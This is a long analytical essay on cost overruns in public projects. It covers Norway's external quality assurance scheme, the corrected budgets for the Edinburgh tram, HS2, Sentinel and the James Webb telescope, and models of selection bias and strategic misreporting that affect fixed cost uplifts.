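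The reduction list makes the cost frame harder to meet. If the road's cost follows a bell curve, the project has only about a 78 per cent chance of staying within NOK 2.5 billion without any cuts. The chance rises to 85 per cent only if the agency is willing to make every cut on the list.

### Do projects stay within the cost frame?

The Concept Research Programme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) collects the documents and final costs of projects in the scheme. This gives Norway the kind of record that Mott MacDonald found missing in Britain. The Ministry of Finance pays for the programme, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *State's large investments smarter than many people think*. The ministry therefore funds most of the research on a scheme it runs, but the researchers have still published unfavourable results.

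The earliest count, by Samset and Volden in 2013, covered 40 road, rail, defence, IT and building projects. Later counts come from Welde and Klakegg's *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) and a Concept presentation (2025) on 111 finished projects. The table compares these counts with the 85 per cent of projects that would stay within their frames if the P85 estimates were calibrated. It also includes 22 roads from a study by Odeck and colleagues, discussed below. The last column gives the probability of at least as many overruns as the researchers found, if each project had an 85 per cent chance of staying within its frame.

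| Study | Projects | Within the cost frame | Number expected at 85% | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samset and Volden | 40 | 32 (80%) | 34 | 24% |
| Odeck and colleagues | 22 | 16 (73%) | 19 | 10% |
| Welde and Klakegg | 96 | about 72 (75%) | 82 | about 1% |
| Concept | 111 | about 81 (73%) | 94 | less than 0.1% |

The first two results could easily be chance, but the larger samples show that projects overrun more often than a true P85 would allow. (These are not four separate tests, because many of the same projects probably appear in several counts.)

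The reduction lists could explain much of the shortfall. If agencies rarely made the cuts, and the lists were typically as long as in the road example, about 22 per cent of projects should overrun. Chance could account for the difference between that and Concept's 27 per cent. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare each project's final cost with its original P85 and record which cuts the agency made.

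The steering frame has done better by this test. Concept found that 58 per cent of the 111 projects in its sample finished above it. About half should, and with a sample of that size the difference could be chance. The average project finished 5 per cent below its cost frame. Concept calls cost control reasonably good, but says the results are getting worse. About half of the projects were late.

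These figures count against the suspicion that agencies meet their budgets because the budgets are generous. If the frames were much too high, far fewer than 15 per cent of projects would exceed them. Some individual frames may still have been generous.

### Roads before and after the scheme

Projects that stayed within budget might have done so without external review. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, therefore compared large road projects estimated before the scheme began with those estimated afterwards. They measured overruns against the cost frame, in 2012 prices.

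| | 18 roads before 2000 | 22 roads from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | NOK 779m | NOK 1,314m |
| Average overrun | +13% | −11% |
| Standard deviation of overruns | 21.5 points | 17.2 points |
| Share that overran | 72% | 27% |

The fall in the average overrun is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Odeck and colleagues conclude that the scheme reduced overruns but did not make the roads agency's estimates more accurate. They think the agency began to overestimate costs, probably to avoid going over budget. The consultants' estimates were on average 3 per cent too high, compared with 11 per cent for the agency's, although the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.07).

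The claim that the agency overestimated is doubtful, because Odeck and colleagues judged its P85 estimates as if they were best guesses. A good P85 should be well above the average cost. In the road example, every estimate is correct, yet the average cost is 12 per cent below the cost frame, almost exactly the gap they found. With overruns as spread out as those in their data, the average cost would have to be about 18 per cent below the frame for 85 per cent of roads to stay within it, which suggests that the agency's frames were slightly too low.

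The same problem affects the comparison with the consultants. If the consultants' figures were also P85s, as the paper's definition of overrun implies, an average error of 3 per cent is a bad result, because with the same spread of overruns about 43 per cent of roads would have exceeded a figure that only 15 per cent should exceed. If the figures were P50s, the consultants did well, but comparing their P50s with the agency's P85s would be unfair. A fair test would compare the two sides' P50s, then count how many roads exceeded each side's P85.

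The baseline may also explain part of the improvement. The paper treats the pre-2000 estimates as P85s too, without an explanation of how the agency calculated them. If they were ordinary best guesses, the higher baseline after 2000 would by itself lower the measured overrun. In the road example, it lowers the overrun by 12 percentage points, half the fall that Odeck and colleagues found.

To check for other causes, the researchers also looked at smaller roads, most of which were outside the scheme.

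| Size of road | Average overrun before 2000 | Average overrun from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under NOK 50m | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| NOK 50m–100m | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Over NOK 100m | 9.4% | −3.8% |

Overruns on small roads did not fall, which is useful evidence against a general improvement. But small roads are a weak comparison group. The roads agency estimated them differently and did not put them out to tender, so a change in how it managed large contracts would not have affected them. Odeck had earlier suggested that the agency's reorganisation might explain some of the improvement in large projects.

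Roads that cost over NOK 100 million but were too small for the scheme would be a better comparison. Odeck and colleagues say that overruns fell significantly on those too, and suggest that better estimating spread from the reviewed projects. That is possible, but another reform would produce the same pattern. The published tables disagree, so they can't be used to calculate a separate figure for the smaller roads. The 51 large roads should include the 22 reviewed ones, yet the largest saving after 2000 is 39 per cent among the 51 and 47 per cent among the 22.

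The scheme probably reduced overruns on large roads, but by less than the 24 percentage points in the headline comparison. Norway's overruns were also fairly low to begin with, so its results are uncertain evidence of what external review would achieve where estimates are much worse.

### Cost growth before the budget

All these comparisons start when Parliament sets the budget. By then planners may have worked on the project for years, and its estimate may have risen several times. *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* (Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, 2025), a Concept report on cost control in early planning, combines earlier Norwegian studies of this growth with new data.

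| Projects | Period measured | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 projects | First estimate to Parliament's decision | 70% to 1,300% |
| 15 roads | First mention in Parliament to completion | 53% on average |
| 21 roads | Priority in the national transport plan to completion | 38% on average |
| 31 roads | Steering frame to completion | 1% on average |
| 27 projects | QA1 to QA2 | 43% on average |

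The samples differ, so the rows cannot simply be subtracted from one another. Still, the roads' cost estimates rose sharply during planning, and their final costs then matched their steering frames almost exactly on average. Suppose the Cabinet picks a concept at NOK 1 billion and the estimate grows by 43 per cent before QA2. If Parliament approves a steering frame of NOK 1.43 billion and the project meets it, the project officially has no overrun, although the Cabinet might have chosen another concept if it had known the cost. Eliasson found a similar pattern in Sweden, with average cost growth of 69 per cent between planning and the formal decision, but only 1 per cent during construction.

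The 43 per cent figure, from a study by Jordal, reflects particularly poorly on external review because all 27 projects had been through QA1, in which consultants checked their estimates. Norway had introduced QA1 partly to control early costs. At that stage, a project may not have a fixed site or size, so reviewers have little information on which to base a cost estimate. The consultancy Menon Economics studied four public buildings whose costs grew by 30 to 138 per cent between the two reviews. It found that low initial estimates, changes in floor area and a weak incentive to keep to the first figure had all contributed.

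In 2017 the Ministry of Finance responded with a cost target for the planning stage. The government or the agency sets the target, a P50, after the choice of concept, and planners must log every change to the project and its cost. Farid later found that 12 projects had become 3 per cent cheaper on average between QA1 and QA2, though several had also become smaller.

Welde and colleagues tested the target on 20 road, rail, building and IT projects. The expected cost at the end of planning was on average only 3 per cent above the target, with a range from 16 per cent below to 38 per cent above. Their interviewees said the target had made agencies more disciplined. But for the 14 projects with an earlier estimate, the cost had risen by 29 per cent before anyone set the target. The target therefore seems useful for revealing the likely cost sooner, but it doesn't seem to solve the problem of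 low first estimates.

The sample probably makes the target look more effective than it is. The agencies helped choose the projects, and the researchers included only those that had finished planning. They left out a new campus for NTNU because politicians had demanded that its cost be halved, which in practice meant starting a different project.

The sample does include a new building for the Tromsø museum, a recent project that failed even though the planning worked. Statsbygg, the state's building agency, planned it against a cost target and completed the design as ordered. The government then decided that the building was too expensive and told Statsbygg to develop a much cheaper, less ambitious version. The cost target had kept the planning under control, but the government had already paid for a complete design.

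### Projects outside the scheme

The scheme does not cover the state's direct investments in oil and gas or the projects of Statnett, the state electricity-grid company. Regional health authorities follow their own rules for hospitals. The state road company Nye Veier and the state rail company Bane NOR must go through QA1, but they arrange their own quality assurance in place of QA2. Estimates for these projects may still be good. Bane NOR, for example, uses an external review similar to QA2, although its management has more control over that review than an agency has over QA2.

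Some of the largest cost increases have occurred at Bane NOR. The Office of the Auditor General reported in 2021 that estimates for the company's InterCity railway projects had grown by more than NOK 63 billion, nearly 43 per cent, since QA1. Bane NOR blamed ground conditions, land purchases and additions to the projects. Much of the growth came during planning, and similar increases occurred within the scheme, so it does not prove that QA2 would have helped.

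Comparing exempt and covered projects of the same type would test QA2 better than comparing large roads with small ones. Researchers could do this for major roads, which are built by both Nye Veier, which is exempt, and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, which is covered. Menon Economics found that costs grew by about 10 per cent during construction at both. This is evidence against a large effect from QA2, but it is weak because the two organisations also differ in their contracts and choice of projects. The ministry's rules allow exempt companies to send project data to Concept but do not require it, so a more careful comparison depends on their cooperation.

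## Projects that overran despite a correction

The Edinburgh tram, the HS2 railway, the Sentinel missile and the James Webb Space Telescope all exceeded budgets that already included some correction for risk or bias. The table compares the corrected budget that officials approved for each project with its final cost or latest estimate.

| Project | Correction | Approved | Final or latest | Increase |
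|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh tram | 15% risk allowance, presented as a P90 | £498m (2007) | £776m to £836m | 52% after inflation, on the lower total |
| HS2, London to Birmingham | 29% contingency | £44.6bn (2020) | £70.9bn to £82.2bn | 59% to 84% |
| Sentinel | Independent estimate | $77.7bn (2020) | $140.9bn | 81% |
| James Webb | Independent review, then an 80% joint confidence level | $8.84bn (2011) | $9.66bn | 9% |

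The HS2 figures are in 2019 prices and the Sentinel figures are in 2020 dollars. The tram and telescope figures are not adjusted for inflation.

### Edinburgh trams

In October 2004 Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, the council-owned company Transport Initiatives Edinburgh, had added 25 per cent to its base estimate of £255 million for contingency and optimism bias, bringing the total to about £320 million. As Flyvbjerg recounts, Arup applied the new rail uplifts of 40 and 57 per cent to the same base and got a P50 of £357 million and a P80 of £400 million. Arup thought even these were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the decision to build and Line 2 had not yet reached its outline business case. It also listed £46 million of possible extra costs for replacing worn-out equipment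 and covering weak fare revenue.

That forecast has no comparable final cost because the city later merged Line 2 with Line 1 and built the network in phases. By the final business case of 2007, the planners had successfully argued for dropping the uplift and kept only the 15 per cent risk allowance. They estimated that the first phase, from the airport to Newhaven on the coast, would cost £498 million.

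The tram opened in 2014, three years late, and went only as far as York Place in the city centre. The council gave the cost as £776 million, but Lord Hardie, who chaired the public inquiry, put it at £835.7 million in his 2023 report. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's figure of a 52 per cent overrun dates from 2018, so it cannot reflect his higher total. The missing section to Newhaven opened in 2023 and cost about £207 million more. The whole first phase cost just over £1 billion, about twice the 2007 estimate, although inflation accounts for part of the difference.

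Hardie blamed TIE above all, which had signed the main construction contract in 2008, before the designers had finished and before other contractors had moved the pipes and cables under the streets. The price depended on assumptions about the design, and the builders could claim more money whenever one proved false. TIE nevertheless led councillors to believe that most of the price was fixed. Hardie also criticised the council's oversight and the Scottish ministers' decision to reduce Transport Scotland's role in the project.

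The 2004 rail uplifts would have produced a much better budget. Added to £498 million, they give £782 million at P80 and £837 million at P90, and the P90 figure almost exactly matches Hardie's total. The match is partly luck, since the city got a shorter line for the money. But an overrun of about this size was well within the range of past railways, and the planners had known the uplifts for three years when they set the budget.

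### HS2

HS2 was to run from London to Birmingham and on to Manchester and Leeds. The first estimate for the whole network was £32.7 billion in 2011 prices, with trains from 2026, according to Lancefield's *HS2 'waste and mismanagement' over as contracts are renegotiated*. In 2013 ministers set a construction budget of £42.6 billion in the same prices. This included £14.4 billion of contingency, or 51 per cent of the other costs, close to the 56 per cent uplift the Department for Transport now uses for railways at the earliest stage.

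Several reviewers challenged the later budgets. In January 2020 the National Audit Office reported that HS2 would probably cost £65 billion to £88 billion in 2015 prices, when the available funding was £55.7 billion. It found that HS2 Ltd, the state company building the railway, had calculated contingency using a method unsuited to such an early stage of the programme. A government review led by Douglas Oakervee, a former chairman of HS2 Ltd, supported going ahead, but his deputy, Lord Berkeley, dissented and estimated that the network would cost more than £100 billion.

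Ministers approved construction of the London to Birmingham section that year, with a budget of £44.6 billion in 2019 prices. This included £9.9 billion of contingency, of which HS2 Ltd held £5.6 billion and the government £4.3 billion. The contingency was 29 per cent of the remaining £34.7 billion, almost the same as the department's mean uplift for railways at the full business case.

The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) gives the latest official cost range for HS2 as £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion, which combines past spending at each year's prices with future work at current prices. In 2019 prices, HS2 Ltd puts the range at £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion, at least £26 billion over the 2020 budget. A P80 uplift of 60 per cent would have produced a budget of £55.5 billion, still about £15 billion below the bottom of the 2019-price range.

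The schedule has also slipped badly. The National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024) reported that the department still expected the first trains between 2029 and 2033. Infrastructure Intelligence's *HS2 to cost up to £102.7bn* reports that they are now expected between 2036 and 2039, and the full route between May 2040 and December 2043.

The auditors attribute most of the increase since 2020 to scope change, inefficient delivery and an underestimate of the time needed (quoted in Railnews, *'More work needed' on HS2 reset*, 2026). The transport secretary called the estimates "overly optimistic" and said construction had begun while the designs were immature (Alexander, *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, 2025). Mark Wild, the chief executive of HS2 Ltd, also blames contracts that left nearly all the risk with taxpayers. Lancefield reports that the company has renegotiated two of these contracts,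 covering more than 60 miles of the route, to reward work that is on time and on budget.

The correction failed at the 2020 approval. The allowance covered only an average overrun, and savings on other British rail schemes could not absorb one of £26 billion. The immature designs were also a reason to use the larger uplifts for an earlier stage. The P80 uplift at the strategic outline case is 121 per cent, which would have given a budget of £76.7 billion, near the middle of the latest range. Ministers would have found it much harder to approve the railway at that price. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) repeats its 2024 finding that the London to Birmingham section alone would cost significantly more than its benefits were worth.

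The latest range may change again. The government accepted it in May 2026 (Alexander, 2026, *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*), but HS2 Ltd is still revising its detailed plan. The National Audit Office expects that work to continue until spring 2027, while construction goes on. In November 2026 the government was planning to restore the cancelled link to Manchester (Vickers, 2026, *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link*). A comparison with the 2020 budget should exclude the cost of that link, because the budget covered only London to Birmingham.

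### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the US Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a land-based nuclear missile from the 1970s. The Air Force initially estimated its cost at $62 billion. CAPE, the Pentagon's independent cost-estimating office, estimated at least $85 billion, and the Pentagon adopted the $85 billion figure in 2016. By September 2020, when the programme entered full development, CAPE's estimate had risen to $95.8 billion. These figures include expected inflation; in constant 2020 dollars, the approved baseline was about $77.7 billion.

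In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost per Sentinel missile, including its share of the ground works, had risen by at least 37 per cent, a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified that Sentinel should continue, with a new estimate of $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the baseline. It also told the Air Force to restructure the programme and withdrew the 2020 approval for full development, as Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* explains.

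Pentagon officials said most of the growth came from the silos, launch centres and other ground works, which they had known too little about in 2020 to estimate well. The original plan was to convert the 150 Minuteman silos in each of three missile fields and reuse 80 per cent of the existing utility corridors. Sentinel is a larger missile, and the conversions proved impractical. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* reports that an official notice of October 2026 called the old plan "unachievable" because of cost, schedule, siting and engineering.

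The Air Force now intends to build new silos. The notice allows for up to 30 at one base and up to 60 at the other two, and for converting some old sites, but Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month* describes a move to all new silos. The launch centres have also changed. Dale White, the general in charge, said their size had involved "a lot of unknowns" and that engineers had since settled most of the design.

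Sentinel is unusual because the Pentagon used the independent estimate and still greatly underestimated the cost. CAPE's analysts rightly distrusted the Air Force's figure, and their first estimate was 37 per cent higher. But they assumed the programme would reuse the old silos, and nobody had established whether it could. The correction therefore failed at the 2020 milestone, when officials treated an unfinished ground design as firm enough for a baseline.

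The new estimate may have the same weakness. GAO says it is unclear whether the 2024 review's cost and schedule figures are reliable, because engineers are still designing the silo and the launch centre. Only four of 15 critical technologies are mature, and programmers have written about 18 per cent of the software. White told reporters in September 2026, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now" (Military Times, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, 2026).

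The Pentagon nevertheless aimed to approve full development again in December 2026. The Air Force does not expect to finish the environmental review of the new silo sites until spring 2028, so the next baseline could again depend on construction plans that later change. White also said that CAPE and the Air Force's cost agency were now integrated into the work, which makes it easier for the two offices to share a wrong assumption about the ground works.

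### The James Webb Space Telescope

In 2009 NASA committed to launch the James Webb telescope in June 2014, at a life-cycle cost of $4.96 billion. The next year, costs were rising so fast that Senator Barbara Mikulski asked for an independent review. A panel under John Casani, a veteran NASA engineer, found that the engineering was sound, but that managers had set the budget without a current bottom-up estimate and had left too little in reserve. The panel thought the telescope would cost at least $6.5 billion and could launch in September 2015 at the earliest, if NASA found about $250 million extra in each of the next two years.

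NASA did not get the money that quickly, and in September 2011 it set a new baseline of $8.835 billion, with a launch in October 2018. It gave this plan a joint confidence level of 80 per cent, above its usual 70. The new cost was 36 per cent higher than the panel's minimum, which shows how much the panel's estimate had depended on its assumption about funding.

The new plan seemed to work for several years. In 2015 the NASA Office of Inspector General listed the telescope among projects that appeared to be within their cost and schedule estimates. Then problems emerged as the contractor, Northrop Grumman, assembled and tested the spacecraft. NASA postponed the launch three times in less than a year, and in June 2018 it raised the cost to $9.66 billion. This exceeded the $8 billion limit that Congress had set on spending before launch, so Congress had to authorise the project again.

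An independent board under Thomas Young, a former NASA and industry manager, attributed much of the overrun to simple mistakes on the factory floor. Workers had cleaned propulsion valves with the wrong solvent, applied too much voltage to some components and fitted fasteners that came loose from the sunshield cover during a test. The board estimated that these errors delayed the project by about 18 months and added about $600 million, nearly three quarters of the $828 million increase. It also criticised excessive optimism and the project's lack of experience with anything like the sunshield.

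The telescope launched in December 2021 and has worked extremely well. It cost 9 per cent more than the 2011 baseline and nearly twice the 2009 one. The schedule overran by much more than the cost did. The work remaining in September 2011 was supposed to take 85 months and took 123.

The correction failed because the simulation's list of risks was incomplete. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned in 2015 that these analyses do not fully account for unpredictable events, and that teams often identify many of a project's risks only later. Nobody in 2011 could have known about the solvent, but a team could have expected some errors of this kind and estimated their effect from earlier spacecraft.

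### Four kinds of failure

All four projects had more than one problem. The table shows where each kind of failure was most important and where else it contributed.

| Failure | Main case | Also in |
|---|---|---|
| Officials approved a budget before the scope was defined | Sentinel | Edinburgh, HS2 |
| The outcome was beyond the useful range of the reference class | HS2 | none |
| Officials reduced or overrode the correction | Edinburgh | HS2 |
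| Managers or workers made mistakes that an estimate could not prevent | James Webb | Edinburgh, HS2 |

If the scope is undefined, an independent team can price the sponsor's plan correctly and still misjudge the final cost. An uplift should in principle be more accurate, because many past projects also changed after approval and their overruns include the cost of those changes. But the uplift has to come from projects at the same stage of design. HS2 had nominally reached the full business case, but with designs that the transport secretary later called immature, so the uplift for that stage was too small. Sentinel's uplift would have needed to draw on large military construction programmes as well as missile programmes, because most of the cost growth was in the ground works.

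The second category needs care, because a large overrun can still belong to the reference class. HS2's latest cost is 104 to 137 per cent above its 2020 base estimate, far above the P80 of 60 per cent, but the 355 railways in the class probably include a few with overruns this large. The department's mean leaves out the most extreme cases, so it does not show what such a case would cost. The UK class also contains few railways of HS2's size, so the consultants would have struggled to detect a link between very large budgets and overruns.

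Edinburgh is the clearest case of officials reducing a correction. A correction can also disappear less visibly, when the department changes its method. On HS2's first phase, the department replaced percentage uplifts with risk assessments, and the auditors later found HS2 Ltd's method for setting contingency unsuitable. It is hard to tell how much the change in method mattered, because the resulting allowance was about as large as the average uplift would have been.

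Sponsors often blame overruns on bad management rather than on the estimate. This excuse is fair if the estimate assumes competent work and says so. It is much weaker for a reference-class forecast, because the overruns of past projects in the class already include the cost of their managers' mistakes. HS2 might well have cost less if every contract had put more risk on the builders, but a forecaster in 2020 should have allowed for the contracts the department had actually signed. The simulation for the James Webb telescope could likewise have included an allowance for factory errors without identifying them in advance.

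### Against the method or against its use?

Edinburgh's planners had a reference-class forecast but replaced it with a smaller allowance, so the case counts against the way officials used the correction. The one method it counts against is the Treasury's procedure for reducing an uplift. That procedure let planners lower the uplift on the basis of an untested procurement strategy, and the resulting contract was a main cause of the overrun.

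Sentinel is the strongest evidence in this section against independent estimating as a method. The estimators were independent, they had legal access to the data, and the Pentagon adopted their figure. CAPE did price the programme it was given, and officials should have waited for the ground design, but Congress requires an independent estimate at this milestone so that officials do not start development on an unrealistic figure. An estimator who cannot judge whether half of a programme is ready to be priced should be able to report that instead of supplying a total.

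HS2 is mainly evidence against how the correction was used, because the department applied an average allowance to immature designs on a project too large for any reserve to cover. It also shows a limit of the method, since even the P80 uplift for the full business case stage would have been far too low, and it is easy to tell which stage's uplift was right only in hindsight. In 2020, a forecaster who insisted on the uplift for the earliest stage would have had to overrule the department's own view of how advanced the project was.

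The James Webb telescope is only weak evidence against joint confidence levels. If its 80 per cent confidence level was accurate, it still had a 20 per cent chance of missing its cost or launch date, so a single miss is not surprising. A miss of more than three years is more troubling, but only the simulation's full results could show whether it gave such a long delay a realistic probability. The first baseline, from 2009, counts against how NASA used its methods, because managers set it without an up-to-date estimate.

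### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

All four projects are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often corrections fail. Suppose an analyst is unsure whether a ministry's P80 budgets are accurate or are really only P60s, and thinks the two equally likely. She draws one finished project at random and finds that it overran. That had a 20 per cent chance of happening if the budgets are accurate and a 40 per cent chance if they are not, so she should now put the probability that they are P60s at two thirds:

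0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67

Now suppose she picks the project from a list of famous overruns. She was certain to find an overrun whether the budgets were accurate or not, so the calculation becomes

1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5

and she has learned nothing about the budgets. Adding three more projects from the same list would not help.

The size of the overruns has the same problem, since journalists and auditors write most about the largest ones. They also have little to investigate when a corrected budget holds. Norway's record, in which about 27 per cent of finished projects exceeded their budgets, is better evidence of the failure rate because the researchers counted both successes and failures. For a similar test in Britain, the Department for Transport could list every scheme it approved in a given year, record the uplift each one received, and publish all the final costs.

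## How selection and strategic reporting affect a fixed correction

An uplift is a fixed correction that officials set in advance for a whole category of estimates, rather than negotiating it case by case. It works if new estimates are too low by about as much as the old ones were, which depends on why the old ones were too low. If estimators are optimistic by nature, a percentage based on the last decade's estimates should still work. If sponsors understate costs to win approval, they can learn the percentage and lower their estimates further to offset it.

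### The dispute over causes

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the root cause of cost overruns is human bias, both psychological and political. They accept that bad ground, complexity and changes of scope push costs up, but say that planners have met these problems repeatedly and still allow too little for them. If the errors were honest mistakes, they argue, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates, and they tested for that balance and rejected it (p < 0.001).

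Some planners have also admitted that strategic reporting happens. One told the planning scholar Martin Wachs that he had repeatedly raised a passenger forecast and lowered a cost forecast to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When both forecasts proved wrong, the politician blamed his staff. More than a decade later, another planner told Flyvbjerg's team that planners often know a budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

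Love, Ika and their co-authors think complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting explain overruns better than delusion or deception does. In Cantarelli and colleagues' summary of their case, estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and the many people who work on a megaproject's estimate may correct one another's biases. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wrote that "no evidence at all" supports either delusion or deception as a cause. The interviews contradict this, although they cannot show how common deception is. Error alone also doesn't explain why nearly all the projects in Love's own sample overran.

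Love and Flyvbjerg disagree partly about what to call the same overrun. If a planner prices a tram line with ten stops and the city later demands two more, Love would call this a scope change, while Flyvbjerg would call it optimism, because cities often add stops.

Ika, Love and Pinto proposed in 2022 that bias and error together explain overruns better than either does alone. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024), Eliasson combines the two schools differently, arguing that complexity makes early estimates unreliable and that political and psychological resistance then stops governments from dropping projects that turn out to be expensive. He does not think the Swedish Transport Administration has much reason to understate costs, since its budget does not depend on individual estimates. Outside promoters do, however, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include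 a project before anyone has assessed it properly.

The causes matter for an uplift because they differ in how long it stays accurate:

| Why past estimates were low | Will the same uplift suit new estimates? |
|---|---|
| Optimism | Yes, unless estimators have learned from experience |
| Complexity and scope change | Yes, if new projects are as complex and as loosely defined |
| Selection of projects that looked cheap | Only if the new project beat similar competition |
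| Strategic misrepresentation | Only if something stops sponsors from lowering their estimates further |

### Overruns without bias

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that lopsided errors do not prove bias. Suppose a ministry can afford one of five roads, each of which would really cost £100 million. The estimators are honest and right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of £20 million. The ministry picks the road with the lowest estimate, which is probably one that the estimators happened to price too low. For bell-curve errors, the lowest of five estimates is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean:

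expected estimate of the chosen road = £100m − 1.163 × £20m = £76.7m

The road costs £100 million, about 30 per cent more than the expected value of the lowest of the five estimates. The ministry avoids an overrun only if all five are too high, so it has a 97 per cent chance of one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found overruns on 86 per cent of transport projects, and selection could produce a share that high even if the individual estimates were unbiased.

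The effect grows with the number of competing projects:

| Roads to choose from | Expected estimate of the cheapest | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100m | 0% |
| 2 | £89m | 13% |
| 5 | £77m | 30% |
| 10 | £69m | 44% |

The overrun shrinks if the roads' true costs differ, because the road with the lowest estimate is then more likely to be cheap. If true costs also had a standard deviation of £20 million, the overrun with five roads would be about 25 per cent.

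To see how large the effect might be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for places in Sweden's national plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 schemes with the best apparent benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the selected schemes had average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15 per cent. With a standard deviation of 50 per cent, the averages were about 30 per cent. These results are within the range of 0 to 50 per cent for average overruns in a review of 21 studies. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but "cannot refute his conclusion", because sponsors may still be misrepresenting costs.

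Later Swedish data suggest that selection doesn't fully explain cost overruns. Eliasson followed 292 investments through the national plans from 2010 to 2022. Between a project's first appearance in a plan and its readiness for construction, estimated costs rose by almost 60 per cent on average, but for half of the projects they rose by 20 per cent or less, or fell. The most common change was close to zero. If errors had been symmetrical and selection strong, the typical project would have overrun too. It looks more like estimators gave the most likely cost and left out the long upper tail, an honest mistake that an uplift can correct on average.

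Adding 30 per cent to the cost estimates for all five roads makes the budget right on average, but the ministry still picks the same road. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that uplifts improve the choice only between classes with different biases, such as roads and railways. A stricter approval test does not remove the overruns either. A ministry that demands a higher benefit-cost ratio will choose better projects on average, but they will fall further short of their estimates, because fewer projects pass and those that do tend to have larger chance errors in their favour.

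An independent cost estimate works better against this problem. If a second team prices the chosen road and shares none of the first team's errors, its expected estimate is £100 million, and adding a 30 per cent uplift to it would be a mistake. If the teams share some errors, part of the bias remains.

### A sponsor who knows the uplift

Suppose a ministry approves any project whose corrected estimate is £140 million or less. Past projects cost 40 per cent more than their base estimates, so it adds 40 per cent. The highest estimate that passes is

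approval limit ÷ (1 + uplift) = £140m ÷ 1.4 = £100m

A sponsor who knows both numbers can report £100 million and always pass, whatever the project will cost. Suppose its engineers honestly put the base estimate at £120 million, so that with the usual overrun the project will cost £168 million. If the ministry responds to the overrun by raising the uplift, the sponsor just reports less:

| Uplift | Sponsor's report | Corrected estimate | Final cost | Overrun on the report |
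|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £100m | £140m | £168m | 68% |
| 60% | £87.5m | £140m | £168m | 92% |
| 100% | £70m | £140m | £168m | 140% |

The ministry approves the same project each time, while the recorded overruns grow and seem to justify another increase in the uplift. This harms honest sponsors most. If a sponsor has already allowed for the usual problems and reports a realistic £130 million, the uplift raises the estimate to £182 million and the ministry refuses the project.

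Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagree about whether reference-class forecasting can cope with such behaviour. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that Flyvbjerg thinks the method has little potential where political bias is the main problem. Kahneman told Park that it also reduces deliberate bias, as long as independent agencies carry out the check, because the forecast comes directly from past results. Flyvbjerg is right about the version that adds a percentage to the sponsor's estimate, since the sponsor can offset the uplift by reporting a lower estimate. Kahneman is right about the version that forecasts from the cost per mile of past railways. It doesn't use the sponsor's total, so the sponsor can influence it only by misdescribing the railway.

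Even a percentage uplift can still work if sponsors lose something by misreporting. Suppose approval is worth £10 million to the sponsor, and each £1 million of understatement costs it £1 million in lost reputation and extra work. It will then understate by at most £10 million. A project with an honest base estimate of £105 million still passes, but one at £120 million does not. A ministry that knew these values could lower its limit to £126 million, so that only projects with honest estimates of up to £100 million would pass. But a sponsor with an honest estimate of £95 million would then have to understate its cost too.

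Checkable inputs also limit how far a sponsor can understate its costs. If auditors can verify £80 million of the £120 million from drawings and market prices, the sponsor has to halve the remaining £40 million to reach £100 million. If reviewers also reject any figure for that remainder that is more than a quarter below the cost of similar work elsewhere, the sponsor can cut it only to £30 million. The lowest total it can report is then £110 million, and the corrected figure of £154 million fails.

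Penalties for overruns deter sponsors from understating costs only if they are large and likely enough. If a sponsor that understates its costs has a 50 per cent chance of being penalised, the penalty must exceed £20 million to outweigh an approval worth £10 million. But honest sponsors can overrun too. If one in five of them exceeds the penalty threshold, a £20 million penalty would cost honest sponsors an average of £4 million each, which gives them a reason to inflate their estimates.

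It is uncertain whether British sponsors have offset the uplifts. Park compared 39 large projects from after the uplifts were introduced with the Treasury's earlier record and found that the average overrun had fallen from 38 to 5 per cent. If the later budgets included the uplifts, an average uplift of about 31 per cent would produce this fall with no change in sponsors' behaviour, since 1.38 ÷ 1.31 = 1.05. The fall is evidence against complete offsetting, because overruns would have stayed about the same if sponsors had fully offset the uplifts. However, the later projects had to start after 2003 and finish in time for the study, so slow and troubled ones were less likely to be included.

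### The costs of over-correction

An uplift that is too large also does damage. Eliasson found that Swedish project managers tend to treat the first cost estimate as a budget to design to. As long as costs stay below it, managers have little reason to look for cheaper options, especially if the search might delay the project.

This spending can make an excessive uplift look accurate. Suppose a road has a base estimate of £100 million and would cost £110 million under a tight budget. Officials give it £160 million, and its managers spend half of the unneeded £50 million. The road costs £135 million, so its recorded overrun is 35 per cent instead of 10. Forecasters who later include this road in their reference class will calculate a higher uplift.

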